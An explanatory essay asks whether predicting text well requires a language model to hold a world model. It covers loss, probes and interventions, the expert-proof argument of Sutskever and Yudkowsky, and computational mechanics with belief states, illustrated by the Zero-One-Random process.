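# Does predicting text well require a model of the world, and would such a model be understanding?

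## What is next-token prediction, and what counts as a world model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every piece of text that could come next. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such networks. The networks are first trained only to predict how existing text continues, and researchers disagree about what a network has to learn to do this well. Some think it must learn to represent the things the text is about, and so form a model of the world. Others think a very large stock of shallow regularities is enough. Even people who accept that there is an internal model disagree about whether having one amounts to understanding.

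### Tokens, probabilities and loss

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of a common tokenizer that splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" and gives the network only their ID numbers, 359, 71 and 66291. The pieces need not mean anything on their own. The network, nearly always a transformer, turns each number into a vector (a list of numbers) and then revises each vector layer by layer, using the tokens that came before. The vector for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" appeared earlier. These changing vectors are the network's internal activity. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability distribution, which assigns a number to each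 token in its vocabulary, with all the numbers adding up to 1.

Suppose the text so far is "The kettle is on the". A model might give "stove" a probability of 0.5 and "table" 0.05, and spread the remaining 0.45 over tens of thousands of other tokens. Training compares this distribution with the token that the text really contains. The score is the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the next token is "stove", the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms). If it is "table", the loss is −ln 0.05 = 3.00 nats. A model that gave the right token a probability of 1 would pay nothing, and the price rises without limit as the probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes are very expensive. For a text of T tokens y₁, y₂, …, the loss is the average:

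loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

A model's average loss over one token of each kind would be 1.84 nats. Training adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers this average, and repeats the step across an enormous collection of text.

Next-token prediction is less short-sighted than its name suggests. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) explains that multiplying the successive next-token probabilities gives the probability of the whole sequence. A model that predicts single tokens therefore also assigns a probability to every sentence, proof or story.

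In training, a language model predicts each token from the true text before it, even where it would have got the previous token wrong. This is called teacher forcing. In generation, each new token is either the most probable one or a random draw from the model's distribution, and it becomes part of the input for the next step. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) treats these as two separate modes that are both called next-token prediction. A low training loss doesn't guarantee a correct ten-page argument, because teacher forcing never makes the model continue from its own errors. Users often care about a different measure, whether the final answer is right, so *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) scores only the last token and counts everything before it as auxiliary computation.

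### What "it only predicts the next token" refers to

Everything so far describes pretraining, the stage in which a model learns only to predict existing text. Developers of chat systems then add post-training, which in Keller and Eisenmann's account begins with specially formatted examples of instructions that the model should follow. Human raters may then judge the model's answers, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. Developers of "reasoning" models also train them to write a long series of intermediate tokens before they answer. After post-training, a model still produces a distribution over the next token, but that distribution has shifted towards answers that earned reward and is no longer simply an estimate of how text from the internet would continue.

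The phrase "it only predicts the next token" accurately describes the pretraining objective and the form of the output at every stage, but people often use it to describe the network itself, where it is much less informative. The objective determines which predictions score well, not how the network computes them. A giant table of memorised continuations could in principle score well on a given set of texts, and so could a program that kept track of the objects those texts describe. Training produced the network's particular computation without anyone designing it line by line, so finding out what it does takes experiments.

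We also can't tell what a network computes just by reading the text it generates. Jacob Andreas, a computer scientist at MIT, opened a lecture with an old test story about two girls, Janet and Penny, shopping for presents for Jack (Andreas (2024), in *Language Models as World Models*). Janet proposes to buy Jack a top, and Penny objects that he already has one. GPT-3, a leading model in 2020, continued with Penny saying that he will get a top and Janet agreeing to buy it. The continuation is grammatical, stays on topic and gives the next line to the right speaker, but it makes no sense. Andreas points out that later models no longer fail on this story. But GPT-3's failure did not prove that it had no picture of the scene, and a later model's success could come from a better picture or just from better statistics about stories of this type.

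### What people mean by a world model

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a world model. Zhu (2026) writes in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* that the meaning "remains surprisingly ambiguous", because researchers apply the term to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together. Melanie Mitchell, who studies abstraction in humans and machines, collects several definitions in her essay *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*. One requires only internal representations that simulate aspects of the outside world. Under a stricter definition, these representations must preserve the causal structure of the environment as far as the agent's tasks require.

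The most testable proposal comes from Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*. Their running example is a neural network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, with its furniture, its dust and the robot. A camera turns the room into an image, the network turns the image into motor commands, and somewhere in the middle layers there is a pattern of activity. That activity contains a world model if a simple function can read from it a simplified image of the world, such as the robot's place on a floor plan. In symbols, let w be the state of the world, α the process of observation (the camera) and f₁ the part of the network up to the middle layer. Let φ be the function that takes the real room to the floor plan, and g the function that reads the floor plan off the network's activity. The condition is

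g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

or, in words, that going through the camera and the network leads to the same point on the plan as looking at the room directly. Real networks meet such an equation only approximately, and Li and colleagues accept a good approximation.

Both g and φ must be simple. Otherwise one could choose any function g, call its output the "model", and find a world model in every network. In practice g is usually linear, a weighted sum of the numbers in the vectors, and φ is something a person can grasp.

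To exclude uninteresting cases, a world model must also be *learned*, meaning that no function as simple as the one that reads it from the network could read it directly from the input. Counts of how often words occur near each other already contain a rough linear representation of geography and some social relations, so a network that receives such counts and contains the same representation may have only passed it on. Floris Takens proved that, for a system whose state takes n numbers to describe, 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are normally enough to reconstruct the state, up to a smooth distortion. A network that only stored its recent inputs could therefore appear to have discovered the hidden dynamics.

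Li and colleagues also want the world model to be *emergent*, meaning that the task did not force the network to form it. A representation of sentiment in a network built to report sentiment would not qualify. The world model must also be *causal*, meaning that later layers use it and its state determines at least some aspect of the output.

A network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews illustrates the conditions. One of its units, since known as the sentiment neuron, tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, which no single character of input reveals. The network wrote negative reviews when the researchers held the neuron at zero and positive ones when they held it at one. The neuron is therefore a tiny world model of one fact about the writer's state of mind. It is incomplete, since the reviewer's mood does not determine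 the next letter. Li and colleagues mention a later paper that questioned how much the neuron matters for prediction, though they consider that paper's results unclear.

This definition concerns the inside of a network, so perfect accuracy is not enough to meet it. A program could predict every board position in noughts and crosses from a table of move sequences, and few people would say it had a model of the game. The definition also allows a world model to be partial. A network may use one only for certain kinds of text, and Li and colleagues suspect this is the most one can hope to find in a general-purpose system. A network may also combine its world model with crude rules of thumb.

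### Maps and simulators

The floor plan shows where the robot is but not what would happen if it turned left, and Li and colleagues deliberately leave the effects of actions out of their definition. Andreas arranges the possibilities on a scale, using the solar system as an example. A printed map lets its owner work out how much farther Saturn is from the sun than Mercury, along with many other facts that nobody wrote down individually. An orrery, a clockwork model of the planets with a crank, also shows when the next eclipse will occur. It cannot show what would happen if Earth and Mars changed places, because its gears fix the orbits. Working that out requires a simulation that computes the gravitational forces. In 2024, Andreas judged that language models in ordinary use were somewhere between maps and orreries. Mitchell, summarising an earlier essay by Andreas, puts a plain look-up table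 at the bottom of the scale. She adds that maps and orreries are tools that need a user, and that researchers poorly understand what plays that part inside a brain or a network.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and a prominent critic of the idea that language models lead to human-level intelligence, reserves the term "world model" for the upper part of this scale, where a model predicts the consequences of actions. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which he co-authored, presents a small working example trained on recordings of simulated robots and other simple agents. One component compresses each video frame into a vector zₜ. A second takes zₜ and an action aₜ and predicts the vector for the next frame. To push a block into a target position, the system uses these vectors to predict the results of many action sequences and looks for one that ends close to the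 goal. It carries out the first few actions, then plans again from the new camera image.

Dubois (2026) argues in *From Tokens to States* that the contrast between world models and language models is overdrawn. He says a language model already meets the action-based definition of a world model, but as a degenerate case whose states are sequences of tokens and whose only action is to append another token. This is right under that definition, but the "world" is then the text itself, and it is trivial to predict how appending a token will change it. The argument leaves open whether the network also represents the things the text describes, such as a kettle.

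A system can therefore meet one definition without meeting the other. A network could keep an accurate map of a scene and use it to choose words, but be unable to work out what an action would change. Li and colleagues also note that a system that counts as a world model in LeCun's tradition need not contain one in their sense. The minimal sense is the natural starting point for the dispute over next-token prediction. In that sense, a world model is an internal representation that tracks the state of what the text is about and that the network uses to produce its output.

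### Probes and interventions

Researchers look for such representations with probes. A probe is a simple function, trained separately from the network to predict a chosen property from the network's internal activity. One of Andreas's experiments used short texts about beakers of coloured liquid, with instructions to pour one beaker into another, mix a beaker's contents or empty it. His group knew what every beaker contained at each point. They froze the language model so it could not learn further, then trained a probe, a single small matrix, on the vectors the model produced while processing the texts. The probe used a vector to predict whether a statement such as "this beaker is empty" was true. They then tested it on situations that were not in its training data.

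The probe recovered the full state of a beaker about 76% of the time. Assuming that nothing ever changes already gives 63%, so the evidence is the margin of about 13 percentage points over that baseline. A probe on a network with random, untrained parameters did no better than simple guesses of this sort.

Mitchell explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* why the probe has to be weak. If a network's activity held only a compressed copy of the moves in a board game, a powerful probe could work out the position from those moves itself, and its success wouldn't show that the network had done so. A linear probe cannot do this much computing, so when it succeeds, the position must already be in the network's activity in a form that is easy to read.

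Even then, the network may not use it. Suppose half of the numbers in a layer encode the vacuum cleaner's floor plan, but all the later layers use only the other half. A probe would read the plan perfectly, yet erasing the plan would not change any motor command. Li and colleagues consider this plausible because a layer with thousands of numbers has so many possible weighted sums that some are likely to match a simple fact about the world by accident.

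An intervention directly tests whether a language model uses its supposed world model. The researcher changes the model's internal activity, leaves the input alone, and checks whether the output changes as the supposed world model predicts. Holding the sentiment neuron at a fixed value was an intervention. In the beaker experiment, Andreas's group took two texts, one that left the first beaker empty and one that left the second beaker empty. They combined the first beaker's vectors from the first text with the second beaker's vectors from the second text, which created a state that neither text described. The instructions the model then wrote fitted a world with two empty beakers much more often than they fitted either of the original situations.

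Interventions also have weaknesses. When Andreas and his students edited a model's representation of "fork" so that forks were for chopping wood, the model became more likely to treat forks as dangerous, which is a reasonable inference. But it also became more likely to give forks a property of trees, because the edit had affected mere word associations too. Failed interventions are hard to interpret because a transformer may write the same information into several layers, so editing one layer can leave copies intact in others.

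If a probe and an intervention both succeed, they show that a network has a certain representation and uses it. Li and colleagues deliberately claim no more than this, and consider the question of whether a network "understands" its input likely to cause misunderstandings. This is partly because "understanding" has two senses. Functional understanding is having and using a subject's structure well enough to explain, infer and solve new problems in it. Phenomenal understanding is the conscious experience of grasping something.

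## Why might predicting an expert's next line require knowing the subject?

Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes starts with a supposedly complete list of them, p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. Multiplying them together and adding 1 gives N = p₁p₂…pₙ + 1. N is greater than 1, so some prime q divides it. If q were on the list, it would divide both N and the product p₁p₂…pₙ, so it would also divide their difference, which is 1. No prime divides 1, so q is not on the list, and the list is incomplete.

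If we stop the proof just after "That difference is", the next token is "1". Anyone who has followed the subtraction can supply it. But this proof appears in so many books that a language model could have memorized it, so a similar but less famous proof makes a better test.

### A proof stopped at a minus sign

Every odd prime leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and infinitely many leave 3 (the first few are 3, 7, 11 and 19). The proof again starts by assuming that a list p₁, …, pₙ is complete, this time for the primes with remainder 3. It continues "Let N = 4p₁p₂…pₙ", and the next token is either a plus or a minus sign.

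Someone who only remembers Euclid's proof will write "+ 1". If the list is 3 and 7, this gives 4 × 3 × 7 + 1 = 85, which is 5 × 17. Both factors leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, so neither is the new prime with remainder 3 that the proof needs. A minus sign gives 83, a prime that leaves remainder 3 and isn't on the list. The minus sign works for every list. N = 4p₁p₂…pₙ − 1 is odd and leaves remainder 3. Numbers with remainder 1 always multiply to another number with remainder 1, so at least one prime factor of N must leave remainder 3. That factor can't be on the list, because it would then divide both N and N + 1, and therefore 1.

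The author gives this reasoning only in the lines after the minus sign. To give the minus sign a high probability, a predictor has to use the goal stated in the theorem, combine it with a fact about how remainders multiply, and rule out the more familiar plus. It also needs evidence that the author is competent, since in a weak student's homework the plus would be a reasonable guess. Suppose a predictor using only Euclid's pattern gives the minus sign a probability of 0.05, and one using the arithmetic gives it 0.95. The loss at this token is then 3.00 nats for the first predictor and 0.05 for the second.

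A predictor could still get the sign right without doing the arithmetic. It could recall the proof from a textbook, or use a crude rule such as "if the theorem is about the largest possible remainder, write a minus". The rule also works for primes that leave remainder 5 on division by 6, but it fails for remainder 7 on division by 8. The number 8p₁p₂…pₙ − 1 does leave remainder 7, but so does 15, whose prime factors, 3 and 5, do not. The next step of the proof, that N must have a prime factor leaving remainder 7, would therefore be false, so experts build N from a square instead and rely on a harder theorem. A predictor using the crude rule would confidently expect a line that no expert would write. Every such rule works for some proofs and fails for others. The argument rests on the intuition that, over enough varied text, knowing the mathematics becomes the most efficient way to predict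 well.

A table of what usually comes next would not be enough to predict text well. The mathematician Geordie Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, recalls how Claude Shannon imitated English in 1948. Shannon opened a book at random, read until he found the word he had just written, and copied down the word after it. Matching several words instead of one would give better English, but many short, reasonable phrases have never occurred anywhere. When Williamson wrote, Google found no page containing "tickled an echidna". Even the whole internet doesn't contain the counts such a table would need, so a good predictor has to generalise, though it could still do so by crude rules.

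### Other versions of the argument

In a public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Williamson hides one token in a proof from Robin Hartshorne's textbook *Algebraic Geometry*. A mathematician can see that the missing token is almost certainly the name of a point, but the surrounding paragraph doesn't settle which one. A reader who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be nearly certain. Williamson concludes that a system that is very good at next-token prediction "necessarily has some sort of understanding". He contrasts this with guessing a word in the opening of an old algebra book about a monkey called Genius, where the reader has almost no clues. He thinks most people imagine something like the monkey example when they first hear of next-token prediction, and so they picture a "stochastic parrot", a system that only plays a statistical game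 with words.

The best-known version of this argument comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who was then its chief scientist. He made it in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 (Thompson, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, 2023). Sutskever asked Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone and is about to name the criminal, so the next word is the name. Sutskever argued that predicting that word better requires understanding the book better. He called text a projection of the world, and said that a network that compresses text well learns a representation of the process that produced it.

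The novel is a less clear example than the proof, because the mathematics rules out the plus sign, while an author may choose the culprit for reasons outside the plot. With six suspects, a blind guess has a log loss of ln 6 = 1.79 nats. Someone who has noticed that the culprit is often the least suspicious character can do better without following the clues. Sutskever was also more cautious about existing systems than his example suggests. In the same conversation, he said that reasoning had not yet reached the level of some of GPT-4's other abilities, and that unreliability was the biggest obstacle to making such networks truly useful.

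The same month, Dwarkesh Patel suggested on his podcast that next-token prediction might match human performance but never exceed it. Sutskever replied that predicting the next token well requires understanding the "underlying reality" that gave rise to the text. He said a network could learn from ordinary people's text what makes people act as they do, and could then extrapolate to an imaginary person with far greater ability. This goes further than the proof argument, because there is no text by the imaginary person against which training could score a prediction, as there is for existing mathematicians.

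Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Someone can write the line "8633, 89, 97" by picking two primes and multiplying them. But a model predicting the line from left to right must find the factors of 8633 after seeing only the product, and for very large primes nobody knows a practical way to do this on an ordinary computer. Predicting a text can therefore be much harder than writing it. This is also true of more ordinary text. Predicting the results section of a paper requires foreseeing the outcome of an experiment, which the scientists already knew when they wrote the section. Similarly, predicting which slip a person will make requires knowing the person well, even though the person makes it without effort.

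*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, from the newsletter AGI Friday, uses an example it credits to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors write case histories of patients with a disease that none of them understands, so what they write next depends on the disease rather than on an expert's reasoning. They record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later had a fever. A crude model can guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". The newsletter argues that, to keep improving, a model must eventually form something like a theory of the disease, which the doctors never had.

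Yudkowsky and Soares return to experts in *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, a physics student asks an old professor a question, the professor thinks silently before answering, and the transcript ends up on the internet. To predict the answer, a model has to predict the professor's silent thoughts, including how the professor understands the question, what physics they know and how they will apply it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI able to predict a new answer the first time it appeared would have to be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

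### The argument in four steps

These examples share a structure:

1. Very low loss on expert text requires predicting the choices that the experts made.
2. Predicting those choices requires the information that fixes them, such as how remainders multiply.
3. Training in fact produces a network that holds this information in a form that generalises to new cases.
4. Holding the information in this way is understanding.

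Each step can fail even if the others are sound. A network might never reach a loss low enough for the experts' choices to matter, or it might predict those choices from something other than the information that determined them. Training might produce a collection of special cases instead of a general method. Even a network that held all of mathematics in usable form might not understand any of it, if understanding requires something more.

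The published versions tend not to separate these steps. The physics example, for instance, is a conditional claim that if an AI can predict the professor's new answers, it can reason about physics. That is nearly true by definition, since a system that reliably produces new and correct answers has the ability to produce them. The example leaves open whether training will ever create such a system.

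### Perfect predictors and real ones

In the prime-factor example, a perfect predictor of all internet text would have to factor enormous numbers. Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously won't manage this for primes of significant size. Failing on every such line will raise a model's loss, but lists of prime factors are so rare that its average loss can still be excellent. We therefore can't directly infer what buildable predictors do from what the best possible predictor would do, which also limits what theorems about optimal prediction can prove about real models.

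Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky's essay by comparing text prediction to playing rock paper scissors against an opponent who shows you each move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, which in some sense makes the game much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a player who chooses at random wins a third of the time without any skill at codebreaking. Christiano argued that the difficulty of predicting text perfectly likewise isn't very informative about GPT-4, which is nowhere near perfect prediction.

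The objection is sound, but it doesn't refute a narrower claim of Yudkowsky's. He was answering people who think a system trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. The loss keeps falling as a predictor improves, and nothing makes it stop at the human level. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay defended it on this ground, while conceding that you can't tell from the minimum of a loss function how low a loss a particular system can reach. Others accepted the conclusion but rejected the essay's comparison between the training task and "being an actual human", because people also face tasks they could always do better.

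Measurements of real models follow a pattern that makes the gap concrete. Williamson gives the usual form of these scaling laws as

L(N, D) = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

where L is the loss after training, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and A, B, α and β are constants. L∞ is the entropy of the text, the loss that even a perfect predictor would pay because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as developers add parameters and data, but they never reach zero. The formula also describes an average over all tokens. It can't tell us whether the remaining gap lies in the minus signs of proofs or in the middle names of minor politicians.

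### Thinking in order to predict, or by predicting

A model that correctly predicts an expert's choice may rely on different information than the expert did. It may have memorized the proof, or the author may have revealed the trick in the introduction or may use the same construction every time. In the Hartshorne example, a model could sometimes be right by picking the point mentioned last. The argument applies only to text where such shortcuts fail, and they work on plenty of ordinary text.

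Christiano asked whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict what a person would say, or *by* predicting what a person would say. For example, we can ask a model to predict directly how a news story will turn out, or to predict what a person would write while thinking the question through step by step. If the written-out thinking gives better answers, some of the model's ability comes from copying steps that people use, and those steps lead to correct conclusions for the same reasons they do in people. Christiano thought each approach was better in some ways, because models also have tacit knowledge about news stories that people lack. A nearly perfect predictor would gain very little from copying, but he expected AI to transform the world well before anyone built one, so he regarded the question as empirical.

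This matters for the proof because mathematicians usually leave their scratch work out of what they publish. A model that thinks by predicting people might get the sign wrong in the middle of a polished proof, yet get it right after writing out a trial calculation with 3 and 7. Sutskever told Patel something similar in early 2023: models were bad at multi-step reasoning in their heads but quite good at it when they could think out loud. The model still needs knowledge to choose each written step, but the steps are smaller, and people have left many examples of such steps in their writing. A model could therefore be good at mathematics when it writes out its steps and still be poor at the silent reasoning that the professor example requires.

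*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes a model that reasons in writing before it predicts each next token, so its reasoning can be inspected. The researchers compared 200 of its responses on a set of mathematics problems with 200 from a model that was solving the problems. The solver relied more on breaking a problem into parts, while the predictor's reasoning included guesses about how the text would continue. In a published sample, these guesses cover whether an example, an explanation or a new section comes next, and even whether there is a space before the next word. The researchers see the predictor's reasoning as a sign of understanding beyond superficial correlations. The sample supports a more modest reading, because much of the reasoning in it is about page layout, which matters for predicting text but not for mathematics.

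### How much does knowing the mathematics lower the loss?

Even if knowing the mathematics is the best way to make a correct prediction, training favours it only to the extent that it lowers the loss, and that reduction can be small. Suppose a proof has 200 tokens, of which 190 follow from grammar, notation and the preceding lines, and 10 are real decisions like the minus sign. Suppose also that knowing the mathematics raises the probability of the right token at each decision from 0.05 to 0.5. This lowers the loss by ln(0.5/0.05) = ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats per decision, which comes to 23 nats over the whole proof, or an average of 0.115 nats per token.

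That is a large improvement for a single proof, but if proofs like this make up a thousandth of the training text, the average loss falls by only 0.000115 nats. An improvement that saves 0.001 nats on every token, such as predicting commas slightly better, would lower the average almost nine times as much. A small network can therefore reduce its loss more by learning things other than mathematics. It is also impossible to tell from the average loss alone whether a model has learned any mathematics, because a change that small could come from almost anything.

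The reward looks larger as a total than as an average per token. Over 10 trillion tokens of training text, 0.000115 nats per token comes to 1.15 billion nats. A textbook of half a million tokens, at 2 nats each, contains about one million. Storing a good deal of mathematics could therefore save many times more nats than it takes up. This is roughly Sutskever's view of training as compression, in which a network that compresses text very well has to extract the regularities hidden in it. However, training adjusts the parameters a little at a time on small batches of text, without comparing these totals. When a batch contains a proof, the large errors at its decisions do push the network towards reducing them, but the quickest way to do so may be to memorise that proof.

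*Most of a Formal Proof is Forced*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, gives some support to the assumption that a proof contains few real decisions. It studies proofs in Lean 4, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel checks every proof and rejects any that doesn't establish the stated goal. In these proofs, the goal and the context largely determine the next token, and the remaining uncertainty is concentrated at a few decision points. The researchers use this when they search for proofs, calling the model once per step and filling in the forced stretches between steps without calling it.

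Their result confirms that expert text has a few places where knowing what to do next matters most. It also means that a model can predict most of a proof correctly without any idea how to prove the theorem. In the made-up example above, a model that got every decision wrong could still predict 95% of the tokens correctly.

The paper also reports scaling exponents (the α and β in the formula above) three to four times as large as for ordinary language. If doubling the data removes 5% of the data term for ordinary text, it would remove between 14% and 19% with these larger exponents. The floor L∞ is also small, presumably because little in a formal proof is arbitrary. Proofs in English involve more arbitrary choices, such as whether to write "hence" or "so", and knowing mathematics doesn't reduce the loss these add. Training on formal proofs alone should therefore reward the relevant knowledge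 much more directly than training on the internet does.

Developers no longer depend on the small reward in pretraining because, as the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* points out, they now also use reinforcement learning to train models to complete tasks. A reward for a correct final answer depends heavily on the ten decisions and hardly at all on the commas. Williamson describes AI's recent progress in mathematics as surprising, and credits post-training with turning a raw predictor into something whose mathematics is sometimes correct. Current models are therefore poor evidence of what prediction alone can teach. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's essay called the question about a model trained only to predict human text "academic in 2024".

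### From lower loss to understanding

A lower loss on proofs doesn't by itself show that a network has a general method. If the training text repeats a proof many times, memorising it lowers the loss as much as working it out. Memory helps much less when each text appears only once, because the network has to predict the text before training adjusts its parameters to it. Training on fresh text therefore encourages generalisation, but only to more text of the same kind. A network that can handle the remainders in published proofs may still fail on a type of problem that nobody has written about.

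Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten) compares next-token training with predictive coding, the neuroscientific theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input and builds a model of the world in the process. If the theory is right, prediction can produce a world model that generalises well, at least in a brain. Transformers differ from brains in their structure and in what they learn from, so the comparison makes the third step more plausible but doesn't establish it. Sutskever has come to put less weight on scale. His second interview with Patel discusses why humans generalise better than models, and *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that an age of scaling ran from about 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research would follow.

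If training does produce a general method, the result could reasonably be called functional understanding, since that sense of the word only concerns what a system can do with a subject. AGI Friday goes further, arguing that once an AI answers as only a person who understood would, any remaining distinction is purely philosophical. Someone who means phenomenal understanding will disagree, because the loss doesn't depend on whether the network experiences anything. Even functional understanding takes more than predicting the minus sign, since someone who understands the proof can also explain why the same trick fails for remainder 7 on division by 8.

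## What does perfect prediction require, mathematically?

The argument from expert text assumes that nobody can reliably predict an expert's choices without the information that determines them. For an ideal predictor, a theorem to this effect comes from computational mechanics, a theory of random processes that James Crutchfield and Karl Young helped found in 1989. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) proved the theory's central results in *Computational Mechanics*. They asked how much of the past a predictor must keep to predict a stream of symbols as well as possible.

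### Which histories a predictor must keep apart

Two histories are equivalent if every possible future, however long, has the same probability after either one. Shalizi and Crutchfield group equivalent histories together and call each group a causal state. If tomorrow's weather depends only on today's, for example, then all weather records that end in rain belong to one causal state, whatever happened last week. The word "causal" is a little misleading, because the states only summarise the information in past observations that helps predict future ones. They need not correspond to whatever physically produces the weather.

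By construction, someone who knows only the current causal state can predict as well as someone who knows the entire history. Any other grouping that predicts equally well must be a subdivision of the causal states. If a group contained histories with different probabilities for what comes next, the predictor would have to use a blend of those probabilities, and a blend of different distributions is always more uncertain than the distributions in it are on average. Suppose the next token is certain to be 0 after one history and 1 after another, equally common history. A predictor that distinguishes the two histories can have zero loss, while one that merges them can do no better than give each token a probability of 1/2, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats each time.

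The causal states are therefore the smallest memory that allows perfect prediction. They are also unique, in that any grouping of histories that is as small and predicts as well is the same grouping with different labels, except for histories with probability zero. Shalizi's overview *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* describes any other optimal predictor as "really a disguised version of the causal states".

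### A process with three hidden states

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate the theory with what they call the Zero-One-Random process. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and starts again, so a typical stretch is 011010010. The process has three hidden states, which we can name Zero, One and Random after the token that comes next. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point should give each state a probability of 1/3. This distribution over the hidden states is the observer's belief state, and each new token x changes it according to

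η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the old belief state, a row of three probabilities, and η′ is the new one. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. The **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numbers in the numerator, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The formula is Bayes' rule applied to a hidden state that changes over time.

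Suppose the first token is 0. It came either from Zero, with probability 1/3 × 1 = 1/3, or from Random, with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. In the first case the process is now in One, and in the second it is back in Zero. Dividing each probability by their total, 1/2, gives a probability of 2/3 for One and 1/3 for Zero. If the second token is 1, the observer can be certain that the process was in One and is now in Random, because Zero never emits a 1.

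The opposite order, "10", is less informative. After the 1, the process is in Random with probability 2/3 and in Zero with probability 1/3. Either state could then emit the 0, and each route has probability 1/3, so the process is equally likely to end up in Zero or One.

| Text so far | Zero | One | Random | Next token is 0 | Token after next is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
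| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

After both "01" and "10", the next token is 0 with probability one half. The token after that is certain to be 0 in the first case, but is 1 with probability three quarters in the second. Two texts can therefore require the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for the one after it. If the next token is 0, the texts become "010", which is certain to continue with 0, and "100", which is certain to continue with 1. A predictor that had discarded the distinction between "01" and "10" would give 0 and 1 equal probability in both cases, for a loss of 0.69 nats on that token, while a perfect predictor would have zero loss.

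The example also shows why predicting a text can be harder than writing it, as Yudkowsky argued with his lists of prime factors. The process has three hidden states, but a reader who starts with no information can pass through seven belief states, and knows the hidden state for certain in only three of them. Shai and colleagues separate the task of learning how the process works from the task of working out, from the text so far, which state the process is in. The average loss is 0.23 nats per token for a reader who always knows the state (0.69 on every third token and zero on the others), compared with 0.69 nats for a reader who knows only that half of all tokens are zeros.

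### Why next-token training can call for more than the next token

Shalizi and Crutchfield point out that their result depends on predicting futures of every length. If only the next token mattered, one could merge "01" and "10" without making predictions worse. But training scores a prediction at every position in a text, and a distinction that doesn't affect the next token may affect a later one. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and carries forward only a fixed-length list of numbers, so it cannot recover a distinction it has dropped. To reach the lowest possible loss at every position, it has to carry forward everything from the past that helps predict any future token.

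Transformers don't have this constraint, because at each new position they can consult the vectors for all the earlier tokens. A transformer could in principle compute only what it needs to predict the next token, then go back to the earlier text for the following prediction. Shai and colleagues concede that the theorem's implication for transformers is "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis. They then supported it by finding belief states in small trained transformers. In *Beliefs in Feedback* (2026), Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues later did the same for streams written by interacting agents.

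So a network that only predicts the next token can still hold information about more than that token. A recurrent network at minimal loss does, but the theorem alone doesn't establish whether a transformer does.

### Tables and shortcuts

The theorem determines which distinctions a perfect predictor keeps, but not how the predictor encodes them. Three consecutive tokens always reveal the state of the Zero-One-Random process, so a six-line table predicts it perfectly from then on. After 010 or 011 comes a 0, after 100 or 110 comes a 1, and after 001 or 101, 0 and 1 are equally likely. (000 and 111 never occur.) This table meets the conditions of the theorem, though it is no more a model of the process than the table of moves in noughts and crosses was a model of the game. It also stores one bit more than it needs, the value of the last random token, which doesn't help predict later tokens.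 Telling the six equally likely lines apart takes 2.58 bits, while the three causal states take only 1.58.

A function always exists that maps the state of a perfect predictor to the corresponding causal state, but the theorem puts no limit on its complexity. Li and colleagues' definition of a world model also requires the function that reads the model off a network's activity to be simple. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer with hand-chosen parameters that perfectly predicts another small process but does not encode its belief states linearly. A linear probe could therefore miss the belief states of a perfect predictor.

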